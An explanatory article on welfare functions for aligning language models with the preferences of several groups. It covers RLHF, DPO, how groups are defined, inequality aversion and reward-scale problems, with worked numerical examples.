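# Welfare objectives for training AI models on the preferences of several groups

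## Preferences, rewards and welfare functions

A welfare objective is a formula that combines how well one AI model serves several groups of people into a single number for training to maximise. Developers train chat assistants partly on human judgements of their answers, and people often judge the same answer differently, depending on their politics, income, country or taste. One shared model cannot give everyone the answer they like best, so some rule has to determine whose preferences it satisfies and how far.

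The candidate formulas come from welfare economics and from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work that applies this theory to language models. Understanding that work requires some knowledge of the ordinary training method, which does not take groups into account.

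### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human preferences and fits a scoring function to them, and finally adjusts the language model so that its responses score well. The book's September 2026 edition presents RLHF as one part of a longer sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. According to that edition, RLHF mainly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and people can easily differ on these.

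The raw material is a comparison: a rater reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

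When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, which causes problems only when there is more than one reward function.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates $r$. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a final layer that outputs one number, and they fit it by minimising

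$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. The loss is large wherever the network scores the rejected response well above the chosen one.

Next comes the training of the policy $\pi$, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training raises the expected reward but charges a price for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

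$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that the reference model would seldom produce. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this penalty on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, mainly because the reward model is reliable only near the kind of text that raters judged, and because a policy optimised for reward without the penalty would drift into incoherence.

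The objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, which is very sensitive to $\beta$. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by one point. The trained policy gives the higher-reward response about 2.7 times as often as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often at $\beta = 0.1$. When $\beta$ is small, a slight error in the reward can therefore make the policy give one response almost every time. Halpern and colleagues warn that this applies equally to errors in how the reward combines the preferences of people who disagree.

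Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the exact solution so that the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between two responses to one prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the policy can learn from comparisons directly:

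$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The 2023 experiments with direct preference optimization (DPO) used models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO does not avoid the problem of disagreement between groups, because it fits the same Bradley–Terry model to the same comparisons as reward modelling does.

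### Groups, group values and welfare functions

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between raters as noise around one shared score, and some of it is noise. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts for sentiment or summary quality, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, though they had a common understanding of the task. But pooled data don't distinguish noise from real differences between raters. If 73% of comparisons favour one response, every rater may lean mildly towards it, with a reward gap of 1, or 73% of raters may firmly prefer it and 27% firmly prefer the other.

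To tell them apart a developer has to keep track of who said what. A group $g$ is a set of people whose comparisons the developer treats as one lasting source of preferences. It can be as large as a country's raters or as small as one person. Each group gets its own reward $r_g$, fitted to its own comparisons or jointly with the other groups', and the group value is the expected reward that a policy gives the group, averaged over prompts and responses:

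$$V_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big].$$

Every policy thus produces a list of group values. A welfare function turns the list into one number. With fixed group weights $w_g$ that add up to 1, three welfare functions account for most of the work:

- the utilitarian objective maximises the weighted sum, $\sum_g w_g V_g(\pi)$;
- Nash welfare maximises the weighted geometric mean, $\prod_g V_g(\pi)^{w_g}$, or equivalently $\sum_g w_g \log V_g(\pi)$;
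- the maximin objective, also called egalitarian, maximises the lowest value, $\min_g V_g(\pi)$.

The utilitarian sum, Nash welfare and maximin belong to one family of welfare functions, in which a single parameter sets how heavily inequality counts. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The utilitarian sum rates them equal. Nash welfare ranks the first higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1, and so does maximin.

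In training, the welfare function replaces the single expected reward, and the KL penalty stays. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) states the utilitarian version this way, with users' average utility as the welfare function.

Comparisons determine each group's reward only up to an added constant, but Nash welfare depends on that constant. Suppose one response gives two equally weighted groups rewards of 5 and 1, and another gives both 2.5. The products are 5 and 6.25, so Nash welfare picks the second response. Adding 10 to every reward changes no comparison, but the products become 165 and 156.25, so Nash welfare now picks the first. The utilitarian choice stays the same because a constant shifts every policy's total by the same amount. The maximin choice is unaffected by a constant common to all groups but can change if the constant differs between them. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong,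 Gao and colleagues, 2024, since revised), a theoretical paper, fixes one constant in advance, large enough to keep every value positive. Another constant could lead to a different policy, as the paper notes, so the choice of constant is partly a value judgement.

### Pooling as a rule chosen by default

The 2026 revision of the same paper gives a small example of why the separate rewards matter. It has three possible responses, A, B and C. Half the population values them at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1.

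| Response | First half | Second half | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

When the comparisons are pooled, every pair splits evenly, because whatever share of the first half prefers A to B, the same share of the second half prefers B to A. A reward model fitted to these data gives all three responses the same score. With a finite sample, chance will put one of them slightly ahead, and if that is A or C, half the population gets nothing. If a separate reward is learned for each half, both Nash welfare and maximin select B.

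The labels alone do not lead a developer to B. The utilitarian average is 1/2 for every response, so a developer who keeps the groups separate and then averages them still has no reason to prefer B. B is also not the only way to give each half 1/2 on average, since a policy that chose between A and C by coin toss would do the same. Zhong and colleagues restrict their reward-based guarantees to deterministic policies, which excludes such a random policy.

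Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a pooled reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, provided it is fitted to unlimited comparisons and can give each response any value. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores a response by the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Real reward models do not meet these conditions, because they are trained on sparse data and must score all responses with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem showing that a linear reward model can then rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

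Borda tends to reward broadly acceptable responses and mark down polarising ones, which is often what an advocate of compromise would want. But its result depends on which alternatives the raters saw. If we add a fourth response, D, that both halves rank directly below B, and every rater answers according to their ranking, B beats two of its three rivals for every rater, while A and C each beat one and a half on average. The pooled model then ranks B, the compromise, first, even though no rater has changed their opinion of A, B or C.

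Borda also doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students with college admissions and learns from its users' comparisons. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total and each loses 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, while each of the remaining 20% gains 20. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so training removes the mention. The example is not a simple case for counting intensity, because the paper also cautions that a model that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

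In general, no statistical method can recover the average from the pooled comparisons, however many there are. An even split between two responses can come from an indifferent population or, under Bradley–Terry, from one in which a quarter of people value the first response 10 points more and the rest value the second about 0.7 points more. In the latter population, the first response is better by roughly 2 points on average. The pooled comparisons and the average agree in the special case that Siththaranjan and colleagues identify, where people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, but disagreement between groups rarely meets this condition.

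Their experiment on real data uses two criteria instead of two groups of people, but the mechanism is the same. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters judged one half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The test measured how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to trick a model into a harmful answer. This happened 52.4% of the time for a model trained on the helpfulness half, 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness half, and 25.1% for one trained on both, a compromise that nobody had deliberately chosen.

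Other steps in the pipeline bring in other rules. Many developers reduce several raters' answers to a majority label before fitting a model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head majority contests they win. An and Du (2026) state as a general principle in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a loss function acts as an implicit aggregation rule. So a developer who pools everyone's comparisons has already chosen a way to combine conflicting preferences, usually without examining it. A welfare function makes that choice visible and open to argument, but it doesn't necessarily prevent strategic misreporting. Raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that explicit welfare procedures, including their own, are also vulnerable to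 this.

### One policy for everyone

A welfare function is needed only when one policy serves all the groups. The alternative is personalisation, which gives each user, or each cluster of similar users, their own reward or model. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) covers both approaches. In the three-response example, a personalised system would give A to one half and C to the other, and everyone would get 1 instead of 1/2. Where that is possible, it is plainly better for the users concerned. But the developer of a personalised assistant still needs a default for new users it knows nothing about, and that default is a shared policy.

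Group values measure how much each group likes the policy's responses, whatever form those take. A shared policy does not have to present several viewpoints in every answer, which is a separate aim.

The idea also does not depend on how the developer learns who belongs to which group. Zhong and colleagues assume that each comparison is labelled with its group. Other methods infer the groups from patterns of agreement in unlabelled comparisons, so mistakes in sorting people cause errors in the group values.

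## Deciding who counts as a group

A welfare function takes a list of group values as input, so someone has to divide people into groups before it can be maximised. How they are divided can determine the outcome, even when nobody's preferences change.

Suppose 100 people use a model, 60 of type X and 40 of type Y, and their rewards are on a common scale from 0 to 1. Policy $a$ gives each X 0.9 and each Y 0.2, while policy $b$ gives everyone 0.6. If the two types are the groups, maximin picks $b$, because the worst-off group gets 0.6 under $b$ and only 0.2 under $a$. If the developer instead groups people by age, and the older and younger halves have the same 60/40 mix, each half averages 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 under $a$ and 0.6 under $b$. Maximin then picks $a$, which leaves the 40 people of type Y with 0.2 each.

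| Groups | Values under $a$ | Values under $b$ | Maximin | Sum, equal weight per group | Sum, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6 | $b$ | $b$ (0.55 against 0.6) | $a$ (0.62 against 0.6) |
| Two mixed halves | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.6, 0.6 | $a$ | $a$ (0.62 against 0.6) | $a$ (0.62 against 0.6) |
| X cut in two, and Y | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | $b$ | $a$ (0.67 against 0.6) | $a$ (0.62 against 0.6) |
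| 100 individuals | 0.9 or 0.2 | 0.6 | $b$ | $a$ (0.62 against 0.6) | $a$ (0.62 against 0.6) |

Only the population-weighted sum gives the same answer in every row, because it sums over the same 100 people however the developer sorts them. Nash welfare with population weights gives the same results as maximin here. It favors $b$ when the groups are the types (0.6 against 0.49 for $a$) and $a$ when they are the mixed halves.

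In the third row, a developer splits X into two identical groups. The minimum doesn't change, so maximin still picks $b$. But X's preferences make up two thirds of an equally weighted sum instead of half, so maximizing that sum now picks $a$. Weighting groups by population prevents this, because each part of X then counts only in proportion to its size.

Splitting a mixed group is different. If a group $g$ consists of parts $h$ with shares $s_h$, its value is the average of theirs:

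$$V_g(\pi) = \sum_h s_h V_h(\pi) \;\ge\; \min_h V_h(\pi).$$

A group's average can't be lower than the lowest average among its subgroups, so splitting a group can lower the minimum across groups but never raise it. Merging groups has the opposite effect and can hide a minority, as when the mixed halves average 0.62 even though the Ys get only 0.2.

If a label is unrelated to preferences, every group it defines has roughly the population's average value for each option, so maximin over those groups chooses roughly what a utilitarian objective would. A developer could therefore announce a maximin objective without protecting anyone. Fitting a reward model to a mixed group's choices makes the problem worse, because pooling choices within a group favours the Borda winner over the option with the highest average value, as it does in a whole population.

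### Demographic categories

Age, gender, ethnicity, religion and education are the obvious candidates for defining groups. Raters can report them in a minute, developers can check a sample against a census, and courts and the public already recognise complaints that a system serves some of these groups badly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), who trained language models on a maximin objective in *MaxMin-RLHF*, name differences in social and cultural background as a key reason why preferences vary.

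The evidence that demographic labels predict individual judgements is weak. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, added components for raters' demographic groups to a model that predicted individual judgements of toxic text, but its predictions did not improve significantly. The title refers to the mistake of inferring individuals' judgements from their group's average, such as assuming that a particular woman rates a comment as the average woman does. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, fine-tuned models on five rating tasks and found that predictions improved when the prompt described the rater's demographics. They attributed most of the gain to the models learning the habits of specific raters, and found little meaningful link between demographics and ratings.

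Welfare functions use group averages, which can differ enough to matter even when group membership explains little of the variation between people. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) cites an estimate that demographic attributes explain roughly 8% of the variance in judgements of whether a text is sexist. That is nearly negligible for predicting one person's judgement. But if a single split into two equal groups accounted for all 8%, the groups' averages would differ by more than half a standard deviation, which is enough to change a maximin choice.

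Which attributes matter also depends on the question, and a list that suits one topic may be nearly useless for another. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to simulate the answers of demographic groups and compared the simulated distributions with recorded ones. Adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender improved the match by 0.199 on the VITAL benchmark, but by only 0.023 on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. Because the groups were simulated, these figures reflect what the model associates with the labels as much as how people differ.

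### Countries and stakeholder parties

A developer often knows which country a user is in, and laws, languages and customs differ between countries. Some of the best evidence on how preferences vary by country comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people born in 75 countries wrote prompts to 21 language models and rated the responses. The models' rankings varied by region. One model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven among those from Africa. But rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people, so part of any regional shift may be noise. Even when prompts were nearly identical, people preferred different responses.

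*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small reward model separately on PRISM comparisons from each of seven countries. Average accuracy at predicting raters' choices rose from 58.6% to 62.1%, though it rose nine points for Mexico and fell two for South Africa. The gain doesn't isolate the effect of nationality, since training on any PRISM raters might have taught the model something about what PRISM raters like.

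A much larger survey, however, found disagreement within countries. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in all, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between responses to everyday prompts. Language models generated the responses, and the researchers selected them by hand so that, for most prompts, they differed along one of two dimensions derived from the World Values Survey: traditional against secular values, and economic and physical security against self-expression. In every country the typical person was near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of these values. A country's group value would average over all four, as the mixed halves do in the example. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) models a demographic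 group as a mixture of hidden subcommunities that judge differently.

Stakeholder parties are groups that a decision affects in different ways, such as the patients, nurses and managers who would all use a hospital's assistant. Shapira, Xiong and Singh's *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* lists differing stakeholder perspectives as one source of conflicting feedback, alongside conflict between objectives such as helpfulness and safety. Unlike a statistical category, a party can appoint someone to argue for it and object to the result. Grouping people by party suits a narrow product better than a general chatbot, where the parties change with every question. It is hard to use PRISM to test how well a person's role predicts their preferences, because it describes raters by background and stated values and does not record their role in any particular decision.

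### Clusters inferred from ratings

If the purpose of grouping is to separate people with different preferences, the direct approach is to sort them by their preferences. Despite what Chakraborty and colleagues say about demographics, their MaxMin-RLHF method does this. It treats groups as hidden subpopulations of unknown size and estimates each rater's membership from their choices. A later section describes the algorithm.

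The most informative comparison of clusters with demographic labels is in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025). A language model read some of a rater's past ratings and wrote a short description of the values behind them. A second model, with 9 billion parameters, then predicted the rater's remaining ratings from the description, the rater's demographics, the past ratings, or no information about the rater. Past ratings improved predictions most, followed by descriptions. Demographics gave a small and statistically insignificant improvement over no information, except on a survey of American political opinion, where party affiliation mattered a lot.

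The researchers then sorted raters into a handful of clusters, each with one shared description. On a dataset of judgements about the safety of chatbot conversations, two clusters predicted held-out raters better than their country did. Four clusters predicted better than religiosity, the best single demographic grouping, on hate speech, and better than ideology on the political survey. The political clusters largely matched the divide between liberals and conservatives, although they were formed without access to anyone's affiliation, whereas the four conversation-safety clusters cut almost evenly across every demographic category. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly found no significant association between its rater clusters and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country, each tested separately.

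But the comparison favors clusters, because Sorensen and colleagues place each new person using some of that person's ratings. A developer doesn't have ratings for a first-time user, while demographic answers are available before anyone has rated anything. The comparison also covers opinions, hate speech and conversation safety, along with chat preferences from PRISM, but the PRISM sample was too small for firm conclusions. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) tested clusters on preferences between summaries. It split 21 raters into two clusters and trained a separate reward model for each. The two models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, against 52.1% for a pooled model and 50% for guessing, which is weak evidence for or against clusters.

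Inferred clusters can also reflect only the differences that show up in the ratings. Zhang and colleagues asked 21 language models for responses in the usual way and found that in 60–80% of cases a set of four contained no response expressing traditional values, or none expressing security values. If religious and secular raters see only secular answers, their choices may look alike and a clustering method may put them together. Asking one model to write four responses representing diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, in which at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

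There is also a moral objection. Sorensen and colleagues describe one of their two conversation-safety clusters by its high tolerance for offensive language. Such clusters may be the best available way to predict ratings, but people who share a tolerance for insults don't obviously have a claim to a guaranteed minimum level of welfare.

### Single individuals, or no groups

The finest division treats each person as a separate group. This keeps minority preferences from being lost in a group average, which is partly why Sorensen and colleagues favour modelling individuals. Under maximin, however, one person with unusual tastes, or one who clicked at random, can determine the policy for everybody. There is also little data per person. Zhang and colleagues report a median of 19 comparisons per rater in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment.

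In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much there is to gain from learning each person's preferences. They brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants and had them talk to several versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without knowing which was which. People preferred the fine-tuned versions to the generic one, but a version that had learned each participant's own preferences did only marginally better than one trained on everyone's pooled choices. People's preferences may be more alike than the other studies suggest, or 19 comparisons per person, made two years earlier, may be too few to learn an individual's preferences.

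Shapira and colleagues describe a method that avoids defining groups. It learns a collection of reward functions from comparisons without rater identities, and requires the share of functions that prefer one response to another to match the share of raters who do. This preserves disagreement but doesn't identify who holds which views. In the earlier example, where two halves of a population rank A, B and C in opposite orders, raters split evenly on every pair. They would also split evenly if the population were spread equally over all six possible rankings. A maximin objective could reasonably treat these two populations differently, because nobody in the first ranks B last while a third of the second do, but the shares alone can't distinguish them.

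### Overlapping groups and fairness gerrymandering

People belong to several groups at once, and protecting each group separately can still fail people in a particular combination of groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem. Its example concerns a classifier, but it also applies to group values. Suppose a population divides equally into black men, black women, white men and white women, and a policy gives a value of 1 to black men and white women and 0 to everyone else. Each race and each gender averages 0.5. Maximin over the two races and two genders therefore ranks this policy above one that gives everyone 0.45, although half the population gets nothing. Maximin over the four combinations of race and gender ranks the 0.45 policy higher.

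This can happen unintentionally. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard training methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports later experiments in which common fairness methods satisfied their constraints on single attributes but still showed substantial violations for combinations of attributes.

Somebody has to choose the groups to protect in advance, for instance all combinations of a list of attributes, because no policy can protect every possible subgroup. If groups could be picked afterwards, any imperfect classifier would be unfair to the set of people it got wrong, and any policy would have some set of people it served worst. With $d$ yes-or-no attributes there are about $2^d$ combinations, and Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated one is computationally hard in the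 worst case. In practice, they used ordinary learning methods to train classifiers that were approximately fair across groups defined on 18 attributes.

Estimates are also poor for combinations of groups that contain few people. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) modelled how race and gender together affect judgements of whether a conversation is safe. For Latinx raters whose gender was recorded as "other", it estimated a combined effect of −0.02, with an interval from −3.8 to 3.1. A maximin objective that ignored this uncertainty could prioritise a tiny group only because sampling error made it look worst off.

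In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let groups overlap rather than dividing the population into separate cells. A developer names the groups in advance, and the method learns one policy that can see which groups a user belongs to. It guarantees that, within each group, no single fixed way of answering would be much more popular than the policy. The data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest, so the method needs ten times as many raters when the smallest group is 1% of the population as when it is 10%. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on human ratings of four coffees. For each group, they divided the welfare it could have had from its best fixed choice by the welfare it got. For the worst-served group the ratio was 1.08, against 1.28 for a method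 that ignored groups. Part of that gain comes from serving different people differently, which a policy that treats everyone the same can't do.

A weighted sum counts someone who belongs to three named groups three times unless the weights correct for the overlap. Maximin does not have this problem because it depends only on the lowest group's value.

### Who draws the lines

People have a stake in how groups are defined because splitting or merging groups can change the outcome. If each group has equal weight, a faction gains by registering as two groups. Under maximin, a badly served minority gains by being recognized as a separate group, and people who would be worse off if it were protected have a reason to keep it inside a larger one.

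So far, researchers have mostly chosen the groups themselves, under practical constraints. Oh and colleagues left out the United States and the United Kingdom because they took these countries to represent majority opinion, and several other countries because too few people from them had taken part. Companies have defined groups too. Kearns and colleagues mention a Facebook hate-speech policy, which the news organisation ProPublica described in 2017, that protected any combination of protected attributes, so black women counted as a group in their own right.

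Developers also choose whose ratings to collect. In the PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues drew random panels of participants, assigned each panel's favourite model to a whole population, and measured how well that population liked it. In one comparison, panels of 100 white participants appeared to choose better for the whole population than representative panels did, but left non-white participants worse off. Any group weights a developer chose afterwards would apply to the ratings from such a sample.

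People seem to care how a system classifies them. Participants in PRISM-X looked more favourably on methods that ask for their preferences than on methods that infer them from demographics, chat history or a psychological profile. Sorensen and colleagues argue for written value descriptions because people can read and correct them, and because values, unlike a birthplace, are at least partly chosen. They also acknowledge that an inferred description is a guess about someone's values, and that the person may not want those values exposed. They would still collect demographic data even where it predicts little, because without it a developer can't check whether a policy serves some demographic groups worse than others.

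## Choosing how much the objective dislikes inequality

After choosing the groups, a developer decides how large a loss to a well-served group is justified by a given gain to a badly served one. Economists express this tradeoff as one number, α, called inequality aversion. The utilitarian sum, Nash welfare and maximin correspond to three values of α, and a developer can also choose any value in between.

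### One family with one parameter

For positive group values, the family is

$$W_\alpha(\pi)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\displaystyle\sum_g w_g\,V_g(\pi)^{1-\alpha} & \alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\neq 1,\\[2mm] \displaystyle\sum_g w_g\log V_g(\pi) & \alpha=1.\end{cases}$$

Economists call these functions isoelastic, and network engineers, who use them to share out bandwidth, call them α-fair. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) borrows the idea from network engineering to train one model on data held by many separate devices.

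One extra unit of value for group $g$ adds $w_g V_g^{-\alpha}$ to welfare. If two groups have equal weights and values of 1 and 9, an extra unit for the worse-off group therefore counts $9^\alpha$ times as much as one for the better-off group. The two units count the same at α = 0, while the worse-off group's unit counts 3 times as much at α = 0.5, 9 times at α = 1, and 81 times at α = 2.

The utilitarian sum is the case α = 0. At α = 1 the first line of the formula would divide by zero, but subtracting the constant $1/(1-\alpha)$ from each term does not change any ranking, and $(V^{1-\alpha}-1)/(1-\alpha)$ approaches $\log V$ as α approaches 1, which gives Nash welfare. As α grows, the lowest value dominates. For example, with α = 4 and group values of 6 and 3, the two terms are proportional to 1/216 and 1/27, so the worse-off group accounts for eight ninths of the total. In the limit the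 rule is maximin, and the fixed weights $w_g$ no longer affect the ranking.

The numbers $W_\alpha$ produces are hard to read, because their units change with α. The generalised mean gives the same ranking in the units of the original values:

$$M_p(\pi)=\Big(\sum_g w_g V_g(\pi)^{p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p=1-\alpha.$$

The equally distributed equivalent is the value that, if every group received it, would be just as good as the actual distribution. For example, suppose there are three policies and two equally weighted groups. P gives the groups 9 and 1, Q gives them 6 and 3, and R gives them 4 and 3.5.

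| α | P = (9, 1) | Q = (6, 3) | R = (4, 3.5) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 5.00 | 4.50 | 3.75 | P |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.37 | 3.75 | Q |
| 1 (Nash) | 3.00 | 4.24 | 3.74 | Q |
| 2 | 1.80 | 4.00 | 3.73 | Q |
| 4 | 1.26 | 3.63 | 3.72 | R |
| ∞ (maximin) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.50 | R |

The choice changes from P to Q at an α of about 0.3, where $9^p+1^p=6^p+3^p$, and from Q to R at about 3.4. Q is chosen over the wide range between them, so a developer doesn't need a precise α in this example. R's score hardly changes down its column because the two groups do almost equally well under R, while P's score falls by four fifths.

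### Converting between papers

Notation for this family varies between papers, and the same letter can mean different things. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, use α as above. Zhong and colleagues use α for the exponent, so α = 1 gives the utilitarian sum and α = 0 gives Nash welfare. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, writes the exponent as $p$. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) also uses $p$, while *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) uses $q$. Li and colleagues use $q$ differently. They raise each device's loss to the power $q+1$ and minimise the sum.

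| Source | Symbol | In terms of α here | Utilitarian | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layard and Oparina | α | α | 0 | 1 | ∞ |
| Cousins | $p$ | 1 − α | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| Zhong and colleagues | α | 1 − α | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* | $q$ | 1 − α | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| Li and colleagues | $q$, on losses | no equivalent | 0 (average loss) | none | ∞ (worst loss) |

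There is no conversion for losses because, as Cousins shows, minimising a fair function of losses is generally different from maximising a fair function of gains. Suppose classifier A makes errors on 10% of one group's cases and 40% of another's, while classifier B makes errors on 28% of each. The sum of squared error rates (Li's $q=1$) is 0.170 for A and 0.157 for B, so B is better because its loss is lower. Nash welfare on accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for A and 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52 for B, so A is better because its welfare is higher. For losses without an upper limit, such as the log loss that developers use to fit reward models, there is generally no way to define a matching positive gain without changing which model is best.

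### What each rule needs from the reward scale

The P, Q, R example assumed that the numbers have a meaningful zero and that a unit means the same for both groups. The choices change when either assumption fails.

| Change to the values | Utilitarian | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | Q | R |
| Add 10 to every value | P | P | R |
| Add 10 to group 2's values only | P | P | P |
| Multiply group 2's values by 10 | R | Q | P |

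Adding 10 to everything turns P into (19, 11) and Q into (16, 13), with products of 209 and 208, so Nash welfare narrowly picks P. Under P, the first group used to get nine times as much as the second, and now it gets less than twice as much. The choice now switches from P to Q at an α of about 1.1 and from Q to R at about 12. Adding a constant works like lowering α, and for any fixed α a large enough constant gives the utilitarian choice.

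Comparisons can't determine that constant, however many a developer collects, so Zhong and colleagues fix one in advance. All their guarantees hold only for that choice. A Nash objective is not fully specified unless the developer states the constant.

The comparisons determine each group's values only up to a constant, which can differ between groups. In the third row of the table, adding 10 to group 2's values alone makes group 1 the worse-off group under every policy, so maximin picks P instead of R. According to the appendix to Zhong and colleagues, the utilitarian sum is the only member of the family whose choice of policy is unaffected by such shifts.

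Changing the unit of one group's values can change what some rules pick. When we multiply group 2's values by 10, the products for P, Q and R are 90, 180 and 140, so Nash welfare still picks Q. The sum now picks R because group 2's values dominate it, and maximin now picks P because group 1 has become the worse-off group. Nash welfare is the only member of the family whose choice stays the same when each group's values are rescaled separately, which is a reason Zhong and colleagues give for making it their main example.

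In a Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of preferring the response with the higher reward. This doesn't make rewards comparable between groups, because the gap reflects how consistently raters choose as well as how much they care. Suppose a group prefers one response by a gap of 2, which would mean choosing it 88% of the time, but its raters answer half the questions at random. They will choose it only 69% of the time, and the fitted gap will be 0.8. A utilitarian sum would then give that group's preference less than half the weight it should have.

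Nash bargaining deals with both problems by measuring each group's gain from a starting point $d_g$:

$$\max_\pi\ \prod_g \big(V_g(\pi)-d_g\big)^{w_g},\qquad V_g(\pi)>d_g.$$

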